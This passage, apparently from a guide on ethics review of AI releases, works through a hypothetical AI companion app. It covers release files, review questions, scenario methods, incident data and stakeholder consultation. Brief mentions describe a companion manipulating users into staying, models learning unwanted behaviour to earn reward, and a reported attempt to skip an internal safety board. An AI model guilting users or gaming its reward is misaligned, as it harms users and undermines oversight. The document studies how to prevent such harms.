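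Launch approval also comes late, whereas a grant comes when researchers can still change their plans. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make permission to hire depend on the review. They could do the same with computing budgets, so that the companion team would get computing time for its main training run only after explaining what it would reward the model for. OpenAI has proposed safety documentation for frontier training, which is a related condition. A developer could require an early review before granting the computing budget and a final review before approving the launch.

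A company has more reason than a university to get around its own review, because a developer loses sales by holding back a finished product, while HAI can give its money to another project. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Murati said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. The engineer who deploys the companion should therefore need the panel's signed decision, not just a manager's word that the panel has agreed.

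### The release file

The developer's written case, or release file, should let someone who has never met the project team work out who might be hurt and what the developer will do about it. Every team whose release goes to full review should complete the whole file. Applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme filled in an ethics checklist but had to attach a fuller account only if they declared an issue, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. This rule gave applicants a small reason to tick "no", although outside experts could still catch an omission.

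The file should begin with the intended users and the form of release. The companion developer would state its forecasts of total users and users under 18, and explain where they come from. The file should also describe the unintended users the product will probably have. If the developer wants to offer both hosted access and downloadable weights, it must describe the risks of each separately.

For each test, the developer should give the model version, who ran the test, how many times the model failed, and what the test could not detect. Large developers already have much of this material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, market analyses and experience with earlier models among the sources for the company's risk assessments. But in May 2026 OpenAI was estimating the severity and probability of harm only for certain weapons, cyberattacks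 and loss of control. It was still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, the category closest to a companion that makes people feel guilty for hanging up.

The limits of a test matter most when harm builds up slowly. OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks had more chances to do something unwanted because it kept working. Likewise, a ten-minute test of the companion can't show what happens to someone who talks to it every night for three months.

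The file should then list the risks separately for each affected group, because adult users, teenagers, relatives whom users talk about, and people who get calls in a cloned voice face different dangers. The list will be incomplete, so reviewers also need their own methods for finding risks.

The developer should give evidence that each mitigation works. Stanford's researchers can usually offer only a commitment, because they haven't built anything yet, but a developer with a finished model can test its safeguards. Even at the proposal stage, Stanford's reviewers look for details of how a commitment will be met. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool whose designers promise "augmenting, not replacing" a doctor's judgement. The panel might ask how the design would achieve that, since a busy doctor could still accept whatever the tool suggested.

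The file also needs a section on alternatives, which Stanford's form doesn't have. The companion developer should compare its plan with admitting only adults, offering only hosted access, waiting three months, and not releasing the model. It should explain who would gain and who would lose under each option. If it claims that lonely people would suffer without the product, it should describe what help they have now.

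Finally, the developer should list what it has withheld from the reviewers and explain why. It may have good reasons, such as protecting the private conversations of staff who tried the companion. But if the panel can't read any real conversations, it should know that before it relies on the developer's summary of them. A named executive should sign a statement that the list is complete, so that someone is responsible if it isn't.

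### One risk, described badly and well

The table shows two ways the developer could report the companion's five bad responses in 1,000 test conversations about self-harm.

| | Badly filled in | Well filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Some users may raise sensitive topics. | A user under 18 hints at self-harm, and the companion ignores the hint or agrees that nobody would care. |
| Who and how many | All users; unlikely. | We expect 100,000 users under 18. If 2% of them hint at self-harm once in six months, that means 2,000 conversations and about 10 bad responses. The 2% is a guess. |
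| Test results | The model passed our safety tests. | Five bad responses in 1,000 conversations. The true rate could be about 0.2% to 1.2%, which would mean 3 to 23 bad responses. Adults played the teenagers, for ten minutes each. |
| Principle | We take wellbeing seriously. | A child in danger should reach a human being quickly. |
| Commitment | We will keep improving the model. | We will admit only adults until a new version gets through 3,000 fresh test conversations without a bad response. A separate program will check live conversations and alert trained staff. |
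| Evidence for the safeguard | None. | The program caught four of the five bad responses. Five cases are too few to establish how reliable it is. |
| Remaining risk | Minimal. | Some teenagers will claim to be adults. If 20,000 do, we expect about two bad responses in six months, before counting any the program catches. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the program. |

Everything in the bad version may be true, which makes it easy to approve. But it commits the developer to nothing, and no later event could prove the developer wrong. In the good version, reviewers can check the arithmetic, challenge the 2% guess, and find out a month later whether the alerts reached anyone.

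The reason for using 3,000 conversations is that a model that still failed once in 1,000 on average would have only about a 5% chance of getting through them all without a failure. Another 100 clean conversations would prove very little, because a model with the original failure rate would pass that test about 60% of the time.

The good version still leaves out the problems the safeguard would cause. If each of the 2 million users had one conversation a day and the program wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would get about 2,000 false alarms a day. They would listen to the private conversations of people who were in no danger, and might be too busy to help someone who was. In a trial with 5,000 users, the same error rate would produce five false alarms a day.

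### Questioning the developer

The companion's reviewers have three weeks with the file. They could spend the first week reading it separately and scoring their concern about each risk, as Stanford's panel does, before they meet and send their questions. The developer would have until the middle of the second week to reply in writing, which leaves time for another round if the replies are poor.

Stanford's researchers complained that they couldn't tell how serious the panel thought each concern was. The companion's reviewers can avoid this by marking which questions the developer must answer before the small hosted trial, which can wait until general access, and which are only suggestions.

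Useful questions for the developer include:

- Where did this number come from, and how wrong could it be?
- What did you reward the model for during training, and what might it have learned to do to get that reward?
- Which users did your testers not resemble?
- Which group carries this risk without getting much of the benefit?
- Who will notice if this safeguard stops working, and how soon?
- Which safeguards would still work if someone downloaded the weights?
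- What would you change if the launch were six months away?
- What result would make you cancel the release?
- Who on the project team is most worried about it, and when can we talk to them?

Reviewers should also be willing to drop a question. Stanford's panel asked one team how it would share its findings about sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that communities closer to ice sheets weren't necessarily more affected, and the panel dropped the question. One of the researchers said later that having to produce an answer anyway would have felt like serving a bureaucracy. Another researcher called the last of several rounds of replies "busy work".

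The Stanford founders want panel members to act as coaches, though they found that professors naturally act as reviewers instead. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) defend coaching in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, arguing that researchers are the only people involved at every stage and should feel responsible for what their work does. They also warn that such reviews could become a perfunctory checklist as they grow. In a release review, the panel can suggest improvements but should leave the engineers to design them, so that it doesn't end up judging its own ideas.

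The commitments a developer makes in its replies need to be enforceable. Waeiss and colleagues report that when a project raises complex ethical issues, the European Research Council makes the researchers' promised mitigations part of the grant contract. The companion's panel could similarly attach the replies to the release file and make every commitment in them a condition of approval. The developer would then have to ask the panel before admitting teenagers if the 3,000 conversations were not yet complete.

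## Building scenarios of use and harm

The companion's release file lists the risks its developer thought of and was willing to write down. Reviewers can look for others by writing scenarios, which are concrete accounts of how a release could benefit or harm particular people. "Users may become dependent" is too vague to count as a scenario. "A fourteen-year-old who says she is nineteen talks to the companion until two every morning, and by March she has stopped answering her friends" is much better, because reviewers can ask how often that would happen and what would prevent it.

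### Writing the chain of events

The reviewers should start by listing the people who will use the companion or be affected by it. Its users will include lonely adults and teenagers, but also people with dementia whose children installed it, and people who only wanted a cheap way to practise English. The app also affects people who never open it, such as a teacher whose pupils are too tired to work. Some people will use the companion to hurt others. These may include the fraudster who wants its voice and a husband who sets it up on his wife's phone so that he can read what she tells it.

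The reviewers then take one person and vary the circumstances. The fourteen-year-old might use hosted access, where a program checks her conversations for signs of danger, or a downloaded copy that her cousin installed without that program. She might live with attentive parents or in a children's home, in a country with or without a free crisis line. It helps to change one circumstance at a time, so that if she comes to harm only when the checking program is missing, the reviewers can attribute the difference to the form of release.

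Next they write down every step from the release to the outcome and mark the assumption the scenario most depends on. This is usually the step they know least about among those the outcome requires.

| Person and form of release | Chain of events | Assumption it hangs on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of 14, hosted access | She claims to be 19, talks to the companion every night for three months, then hints at self-harm. It misses the hint, and nobody else knows. | The companion misses more hints in a long relationship than in a ten-minute test. | Run test conversations that continue over many sessions. |
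| A grandmother, downloadable weights | A fraudster copies the files, imitates her grandson's voice and asks for bail money. She pays. | The files make this easier than the voice tools fraudsters already have. | Ask a tester to try it with both. |
| A widower, hosted access | He talks to the companion in the evenings, practises ringing his sister, and rings her. | The companion leads him towards people and doesn't replace them. | Ask trial users how often they see others, before and after. |
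| The same widower, release delayed by two months | He spends the winter alone. | He has no other help that he would accept. | Ask local services for older people. |
| 30,000 daily users, hosted access withdrawn | The developer finds a fault and shuts the companion down overnight. Some users fall into a crisis. | People have grown attached and get no warning. | Ask trial users how they would manage a week without it. |

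Reviewers looking for danger can easily forget the last three rows. The developer will gladly supply the widower's story, and it belongs in the review, but his chain needs a marked assumption as much as the girl's does. Delay also harms people who go without the product, though the news is unlikely to report it.

The withdrawal scenario adapts a warning from *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), in which two specialists thought that children might grieve when a company discontinued an AI toy. One of them also asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them: "Will it ever reach the school or the police?" The companion's reviewers could ask its developer the same question.

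### Methods for finding scenarios

A scenario can address what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen goal. A release review mostly needs the second kind, called exploratory scenarios. A simple way to produce them is the Futures Wheel, which Fröhling and colleagues used. Participants write the release in the middle of a sheet of paper and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They ask the same of each answer, and three rounds are usually enough. If half the pupils in a school year start using the companion, for example, fewer pupils might confide in each other, and the school might then hear about bullying later. The method is good at finding indirect effects, but each round depends on guesses made in the one before.

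A pre-mortem works backwards from an imagined failure. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the steps that the psychologist Gary Klein recommended in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been read, and the project manager uses them to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said nothing until then revealed that the project's software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

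The evidence for pre-mortems is thin but fairly encouraging. The study that Klein cited found that people who imagine an event has already happened give about 30% more reasons for it. Klein wrote that people identified reasons "correctly", but Collins points out that the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good. In a better test, in 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible, and more of the serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This is one of the few studies that compare predicted risks with what actually happened, but it didn't involve predicting how a product would affect its users, such as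 those who are lonely.

Pre-mortems also make people less sure of a plan. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found this in an experiment with 53 students. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between working alone and working in a group. But lower confidence doesn't necessarily lead to a better plan. In the four studies in Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021), 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less overconfident, but they blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

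These were individual tasks, and some depended heavily on luck, so the effect may be weaker in a company. Even so, the companion's engineers might well blame their failure on careless parents and hostile journalists. The reviewers could require each engineer to name at least two causes that the developer controls.

Brey (2012), in *Anticipating ethical issues in emerging IT*, proposes a more systematic search called anticipatory technology ethics. It combines forecasts of a technology's future with ethical analysis at the levels of the technology, the artifact and the application. For the companion, the technology is machines that hold spoken conversations, the artifact is this product with its memory and warm manner, and one application is a care home that uses it in place of visits. Checking each level helps reviewers find gaps. Reviewers of hosted access can concentrate on the artifact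 and its applications, but reviewers of the weights also have to consider the technology, because anyone who downloads the weights can build a different artifact from them.

*What is anticipatory ethics about?*, written for the computing centre HLRS, objects that anticipatory ethics is riskier than a single forecast because it has to predict both the unintended consequences and their effects. The objection is strongest for technologies that exist only on paper. The companion is six weeks from launch, so its reviewers can test for some of the unintended consequences instead of predicting them.

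Ethical impact assessment is a whole procedure that involves more than generating ideas. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's definition of a close relative, the algorithmic impact assessment. Under this definition, the developer anticipates, tests and investigates possible harms before using the system, documents the findings, and then publishes them or reports them to a regulator. The companion's release file does much the same job. Scenarios can inform such an assessment, and *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) offers a guidebook for adding them.

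With three weeks to review the companion, the panel could spend one afternoon running a pre-mortem with the developer's staff, who know where the product is weak. The reviewers could then write exploratory scenarios from their list of people and use Brey's levels to look for what they had left out.

### Who should write them

Computing researchers are using scenarios more often. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers that used them, published between January 2015 and January 2025 and drawn from one large digital library. About two of these papers appeared each year up to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. The main aim was to anticipate threats and risks in only ten papers, and to learn what people need and value in 22, the largest group. People without professional training in the subject wrote or evaluated the scenarios in 64% of the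 papers, and two papers used scenarios written by language models. The growing use of scenarios isn't evidence that they identify the right harms.

Different groups of people write about different harms. Kieslich and colleagues asked residents of the European Union to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could damage the news five years in the future. They kept 119 stories after removing those that were off topic or looked machine-written: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 by people working in information technology. All three groups wrote about fake news and lost jobs. Harm to people's well-being, such as depression after online harassment, was common in the consumers' stories but marginal in the others. The consumers also wrote about people becoming disoriented, whereas the technology workers worried about losing control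 of AI. The creators concentrated more on the quality of journalism.

Some of this contrast comes from the instructions, which told each group to make its main character a member of that group. The groups were also small, mostly white and well educated. Even so, the result should worry a developer whose engineers write all the scenarios, because the companion is most likely to do harm to well-being. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote stories about the good and bad effects of personal chatbots, and the effects they anticipated varied with their background and their attitude to AI. The companion's reviewers could use stories like these as first drafts of scenarios and ask affected people to comment on them.

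Reading stories can also widen the range of harms that people name. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to list the benefits and harms of health products. Among those who read no stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into three of 17 categories: damaged health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. The spread of answers, measured by Shannon entropy, rose from 2.3 without stories to 2.9 for people who read them and 3.7 for people who also discussed them with simulated experts. These values are equivalent to dividing the answers evenly among about 5, 8 and 13 categories. Most participants had a technical background, the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, and harms in rare categories aren't necessarily likely.

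A language model can write many stories quickly, but the instructions matter. The prompt used to generate stories in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) required characters with motives, a time and place, and a plot. It also ruled out solving the problem or having the characters reflect on what the events meant. Other tools start from real incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, which finds incident reports similar to the product a developer is building and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit.

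It is less clear whether models come up with more possibilities than people do. Fröhling and colleagues had AI agents fill in Futures Wheels for four products, including a chatbot companion, with 30 runs for each. They had 42 experts and 42 lay people do the same kind of exercise. The agents found many more systemic risks, which spread through institutions or society. The experts found fewer risks, but evaluators judged them more likely, and the lay people raised more emotional concerns. But *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared models with equally large groups of people on tasks such as storytelling, and found that the models covered less of the range of human responses and stayed closer to its middle.

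These findings are compatible because a model that runs 30 times can produce a long list and still miss the unusual, specific things that happen to real people. The specialists who read the agents' lists said the lists were comprehensive and saved them from starting with a blank page. But they added 19 risks, including the child who confides in a toy, and removed risks that would apply to any AI product, such as data breaches. Models are therefore useful for making a first list, provided that people who know the users then cut it and add to it.

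### Foreseen harms and recorded ones

The obvious way to test scenarios is to wait and see which come true, but Barnett and colleagues report no such test. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison for AI. It compares the share of each kind of risk in three sources: the risks that developers described in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which gathers mainly news reports of harm.

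| | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers said little about people who would use their models to do harm, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. That is a good reason to put ill-intentioned people on the list from the start. The developers' figures count repeated text, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the figures may reflect what developers paste into a form more than what they can imagine.

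The comparison also doesn't match individual predictions to incidents. If a developer warned of fraud and somebody later committed it with that model, Rao and colleagues would count both without connecting them. The incidents are not a fair sample of harm either. A faked video of a politician makes the news, but a man who slowly stops seeing his friends doesn't, so the 2% for overreliance is weak evidence that the companion is safe in that respect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people report so few AI harms that the databases probably give a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

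Incident reports are still a good source of realistic chains of events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm from AI or faced a credible risk of it, and sorts them into types that include self-harm, manipulation and dependency. The companion's reviewers could read the chatbot cases before they write about the fourteen-year-old. They couldn't use the cases to calculate how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many children used the same products without harm.

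### How scenarios mislead

Vivid scenarios distract reviewers from common harms. After reading about a girl who hints at self-harm, most of the panel will forget that if 1% of a model's two million users sleep an hour less each night, 20,000 people will be tired at work or school. The reviewers could require one mundane scenario for every dramatic one, with an estimate of how many people each would affect.

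Teams also tend to imagine users like themselves. When Kieslich and colleagues first tried out their task, participants had trouble inventing unfamiliar characters, so the final version let them write about people like themselves. A thirty-year-old engineer may picture a teenager as a younger engineer. A youth worker on the panel would probably notice the mistake and could write that scenario instead.

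The most serious mistake is to assume that a plausible story is a likely one. Kieslich and colleagues offered a bonus for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible. These are sensible criteria for a story, but they don't measure how often it would happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance of happening. Adding a sixth step lowers that chance further, even though it makes the story more convincing.

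Expert ratings may not correct this. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, the risks that agents listed for a chatbot companion included "widespread social unrest and instability". Experts rated the likelihood of the agents' risks between 3.57 and 3.84 out of 5 on average, depending on the product. These averages don't show how the experts rated social unrest, but they are high for such far-reaching forecasts. Reviewers should ask for a frequency, such as one user in 10,000, instead of a rating.

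The opposite mistake is to dismiss a harm because one story about it is improbable. The girl's exact story will almost certainly never happen, but many other stories lead to the same harm. The reviewers therefore need to estimate the total rate of that harm across all the ways it could happen.

### From 20 people to 400

Suppose the reviewers gather every scenario in which a user is seriously harmed, such as by attempting suicide. They estimate that such harm would happen to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000 users during the first six months. These rates are invented, but a range this wide is realistic for a product nobody has used yet.

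| Expected cases in six months | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 million users | 20 | 400 |
| The 100,000 minors among them | 1 | 20 |
| A trial with 5,000 users | 0.05 | 1 |

The reviewers have no reason to think that the midpoint of the range, 210 people, is more likely than 50 or 350, so they shouldn't judge the release on that number alone. They could as easily use the geometric mean of 20 and 400, which is about 89. If they had decided to tolerate up to 100 cases in view of the benefits, they would refuse the release using the first number and approve it using the second, on the same evidence.

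The width of the range is more informative than its midpoint. An estimate of 200 to 220 would have the same midpoint as 20 to 400, but the panel could decide at once because more research would hardly change the answer. With 20 to 400, the right decision depends on the true number, so it is worth spending time and money to find out. The width also shows how much the panel could lose by guessing wrong.

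The row for minors also assumes that they are harmed at the same rate as adults. If their rate were five times as high, there would be 5 to 100 cases among minors, but the total would rise only to between 24 and 480. A panel that looked only at the total could miss the increase among minors.

A small trial won't narrow the range much if it counts only the final outcome. If cases come evenly over the six months, there would be about an 85% chance of no cases among 5,000 users in the first month, even at the worst rate. Counting earlier steps in the chain of events works better because they happen more often. If one in 50 missed hints about self-harm leads to serious harm, and serious harm arises in no other way, the trial should produce about eight missed hints in a month at the worst rate and probably none or one at the best rate. The reviewers could tell the two rates apart within weeks,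 but this would depend on the one-in-50 figure, which they should mark as the assumption to check.

Hosted access also limits the damage if the worst rate is correct. Four hundred cases in six months is about 15 a week. A developer that noticed the pattern and shut the companion down after four weeks would limit the harm to about 60 people instead of 400. At the best rate, with less than one case a week, the developer might take months to notice anything, but far fewer people would be harmed in the meantime.

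None of this works for downloadable weights, because the developer controls neither the number of copies nor the safeguards on them. The total could pass 2 million users, and the rate could exceed 1 in 5,000. The figures also leave out the grandmother and other people who never use the companion. If the developer learned in the fourth week that the worst rate was correct, it could warn people but couldn't stop the remaining cases. So a range that justifies a small hosted trial could still be far too wide to justify publishing the weights.

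## Consulting the people a release affects

In a stakeholder consultation, reviewers or developers ask the people a release may affect, or those who speak for them, for their views before anyone makes the decision. The companion's reviewers can write a scenario about a lonely widower, but they may not know how a real one spends his evenings. Lay members of the panel help with this, but five reviewers can't know the lives of everyone the companion will reach.

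### Emergency research on patients who cannot consent

The closest precedent in medicine is the US exception for emergency research, such as trials on people whose hearts have stopped. Since 1996, 21 CFR 50.24 has let research ethics committees approve some of these trials without every patient's consent. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires that the patients be in a life-threatening situation, that the available treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the research offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also tell those communities about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial starts, and publish the results afterwards.

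The companion wouldn't qualify for this exception, because its users are conscious and the developer can ask them. The precedent is useful for people nobody can ask individually, such as the grandmother who may get a call in her grandson's cloned voice.

Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, distinguishes consultation, in which both sides talk, from disclosure, in which researchers only give out information. In a consultation, researchers explain why they won't seek consent from most patients, describe the risks and benefits, and respond to what people say. To work out whom to consult, they can look up the age, sex and ethnicity of the last 50 to 100 patients admitted with the same condition. For a study of traumatic injuries, they might talk to teenage boys, who have more serious car accidents, and to the boys' parents and high schools. Informing elected officials is not enough.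 The ethics committee considers the community's concerns before it votes, and the FDA encourages committee members to attend the consultation meetings.

Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, describe how the public was consulted about a trial of two common sedatives for critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. Staff at six hospitals surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. Nine town hall meetings drew 156 people. Another 82 attended nine smaller sessions, in which people with experience of critical illness discussed a particular part of the trial's design. Each hospital spent an average of 139 hours and about $18,822 on consultation and disclosure, excluding the coordinating centre's work. The process took nine months at the five hospitals that joined later.

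The trial's social media advertisements cost $8,291 and had 1.2 million views. At the five hospitals that counted clicks, about 1.4% of viewers followed the link. Similarly, a developer that announces its launch to millions of people has disclosed its plans without consulting anyone.

### Who takes part, and what changes

Emergency researchers often fail to reach the people most likely to end up in their trials. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) analysed surveys of 42,448 people conducted for 27 trials. In the United States, 16.7% of respondents were Black, compared with 29.3% of the patients enrolled under the exception. Overall, men made up 42.9% of respondents and 65.6% of enrolled patients. Survey groups with more Black people or more men tended to be less supportive, so the surveys probably overstated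 support among likely patients. The data compare whole groups, though, so they can't show what any individual thought.

The answers also depended on the question. In the same surveys, 86.5% accepted a trial in their community and 73% were willing to be enrolled themselves, but only 58.4% approved of research without consent in principle. A companion developer might likewise get different answers if it asked people whether the product should be available or whether they would want their own daughter to use it. The reviewers should see the exact wording before they rely on a percentage.

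It is hard to find out how often consultation changes a trial. Lewis and colleagues report that comments led them to revise patient documents, what they said about the trial, and how they trained staff to approach families. They acted on many recommendations but didn't track the changes as they made them. Feldman and colleagues want the FDA to make researchers document how, "if at all", they amend their protocols in response to community concerns. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of patient and public views, found that regulators had never clearly defined the purpose of consultation. Without a defined purpose, it is hard to judge whether a consultation has succeeded.

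Consulting a community doesn't amount to getting its members' consent. The FDA says that a community can't consent on behalf of its members, and *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* adds that consultation doesn't make an unethical study ethical. If 95 out of 100 people in a town accept a risk, the other five haven't, and one of them may be the person who gets hurt. The sedative trial offered medical bracelets to people who wanted to opt out, though the FDA doesn't require this. The grandmother has no similar way to opt out of the risk from a fraudster who has downloaded the companion's weights.

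Ethics committees have also required consultation for software. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* describes a trial of PulsePoint, a phone app meant to get more bystanders to resuscitate people whose hearts have stopped. An Ohio State University board required the researchers to ask the public about the trial and its waiver of consent. In an online survey of Columbus residents, 97% of the 187 respondents called the study important or very important. That is encouraging, but an AI companion for teenagers would probably divide people more than an app that might save their lives.

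### What AI companies do

AI companies already consult people, but mostly to improve their products. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared this practice with what official guidance recommends, using 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, a survey of 130 people who work on AI, and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to give them more say in decisions, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better.

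The survey asked people about a specific system they had worked on. Companies had involved typical users in 58% of cases. Although 32% of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any of them. For the general public, 28% said their system affected them and 4% had involved them. Companies were not significantly more likely to involve a group when the respondent expected the system to affect it.

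Companies also tended to consult people late. Their most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually come after a company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees described users or affected non-users helping to choose a system's objective. Eight said stakeholders' input could conflict with commercial interests. One, who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

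The exact percentages are uncertain. Most respondents came from an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and the sample was mainly male and British. Kallina and colleagues also told potential participants that the study was about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted those who cared about it, so ordinary practice may be worse. The survey didn't single out companies with the most advanced models or ask about release decisions. Still, the gap between how often non-users are affected and how often they are consulted is too wide for the sample alone to explain.

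The developer of an AI companion has probably watched people try a prototype. Those sessions would show whether a widower can find the mute button, but not whether he stays in touch with his sister once he starts using the companion.

### Experts who help write the rules

Developers often ask outside experts to test a model for dangers before release. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found much less documentation of experts helping to write the rules for a model's behaviour. They observed 19 online workshops that OpenAI organised with nine mental health experts between January and April 2024. The experts sorted examples of what users might say, then drafted and voted on rules for the replies. One expert wanted the model to ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the user had.

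The experts had no model that followed their draft rules, so they couldn't check whether a rule worked as they hoped. The researchers' analysis, which was separate from OpenAI's own work, is good evidence of how such experts work together, but it doesn't establish that their rules changed a released model.

Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared editor in which a group writes rules while each member tries them out on a model. They tested it with 22 experts in mental health or law, in eight small groups. Each group drafted one set of rules in PolicyPad and another in a simpler editor with a chatbot beside it. The researchers compared these with published rules, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged 40 of the rules written in PolicyPad (51.9%) to be new, against ten (18.2%) from the simpler editor. Several of the new rules concerned when a model should refer a user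 to a human. One group wanted it to do so as soon as the user seemed to need a specific treatment, such as exposure therapy.

New rules aren't necessarily better, and experts from other groups rated the two sets about equally. The two people who made the final judgements of novelty agreed only moderately at first. Five of the mental health experts had also taken part in the OpenAI workshops, whose participants helped design PolicyPad. For the companion's reviewers, the most useful lesson is that experts should be able to try a rule on the model before recommending it.

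Group members rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness. Reviewers could ask everyone to write down their main worry before the discussion starts. Reviewers should also remember that a psychologist who treats teenagers can describe many of them but can't speak for those who never see a psychologist.

### Choosing whom to ask

The reviewers should first map the groups a release affects. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a workbook from Britain's Alan Turing Institute that begins with the groups most likely to be harmed. The companion's reviewers can go through the people in their scenarios and mark who could suffer serious harm, who would have no choice about it, and who would get little in return. The grandmother meets all three criteria. The map should also include people who would have to deal with the consequences, such as teachers and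 crisis line staff.

Just as medical researchers look at past patients, the reviewers could look at people who have used other AI companions, complaints about those products, and calls to helplines. They then have to choose between consulting representatives of the people affected and consulting a random sample of them. Someone from a charity for older people may know hundreds of cases, but the charity has its own priorities and may hope for a donation from the developer. A random sample avoids that problem but can miss small groups completely.

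If the developer picks 40 people at random from its expected users, and 5% of those users are minors, the chance that the panel includes no minors is 0.95^40, or about 13%. For a group that makes up 1% of users, perhaps the 20,000 who have dementia, the chance of missing everyone is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The developer would need a panel of about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one person from that group. The grandmother isn't a user, so a random sample of users would never include her, however large it was.

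The reviewers should therefore recruit small and vulnerable groups deliberately. They could reserve eight of the 40 places for teenagers and recruit non-users separately, but they couldn't treat the resulting panel as an opinion poll. If six of the eight teenagers and eight of the 32 adults objected to the companion, 35% of the panel would object. Weighting teenagers as 5% of users would lower the figure to 27.5%. The teenagers' reasons for objecting would matter more than either percentage.

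### Asking, recording and answering

The method should suit what the reviewers need to know. Private interviews work best for painful subjects and for people who can't speak freely in front of others, such as a wife whose husband reads her messages. A standing panel of users can describe how their habits change over several months. Deliberative groups hear evidence and argue about it before giving a view, which suits questions such as whether teenagers should be allowed to use the companion. Expert workshops are better for detailed rules. Surveys reach more people, but the reviewers won't learn why someone objects unless they ask.

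People need something concrete to react to. Asking "What do you think of AI companions?" will mostly produce opinions about technology, so the reviewers could instead play a recording in which the companion tries to stop a user from hanging up, then ask what it should have said. In the OpenAI workshops, the discussion became richer once the experts had realistic conversations to look at. To consult teenagers, reviewers would need parental permission and a trained adult in the room, and they shouldn't play recordings about self-harm merely to get a reaction.

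The questions must also come early enough to affect the decision. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* recommends consulting while researchers can still modify a study or drop the plan to proceed without consent. The companion's panel has only weeks two and three for consultation before it rules on a small hosted trial. In that time, it could hold one 90-minute session with each of five groups: older people who live alone, teenagers, parents and teachers, crisis line staff, and people who have dealt with voice fraud. It could then hold longer consultations during the trial, before it decides on general access or release of the weights.

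Afterwards, the developer should record every substantial request, what changed as a result, and the reason for any refusal. The table shows what such a record might look like for the companion.

| Who asked | Request | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Stop the companion from saying it will be sad when someone hangs up. | Accepted. We removed this and tested 500 goodbyes. |
| Older people | Give users a month's notice before shutting the service down. | Accepted, except when we find a dangerous fault. |
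| Crisis line staff | Connect users in danger directly to a counsellor. | Partly accepted. We will offer this during the trial wherever a service has agreed to take the calls. |
| Users' relatives | Let us see and delete what users say about us. | Refused. We would have to show relatives private conversations. The companion will no longer store other people's health details. |
| Fraud victims | Don't publish the weights. | Undecided. The panel will consider this separately. |

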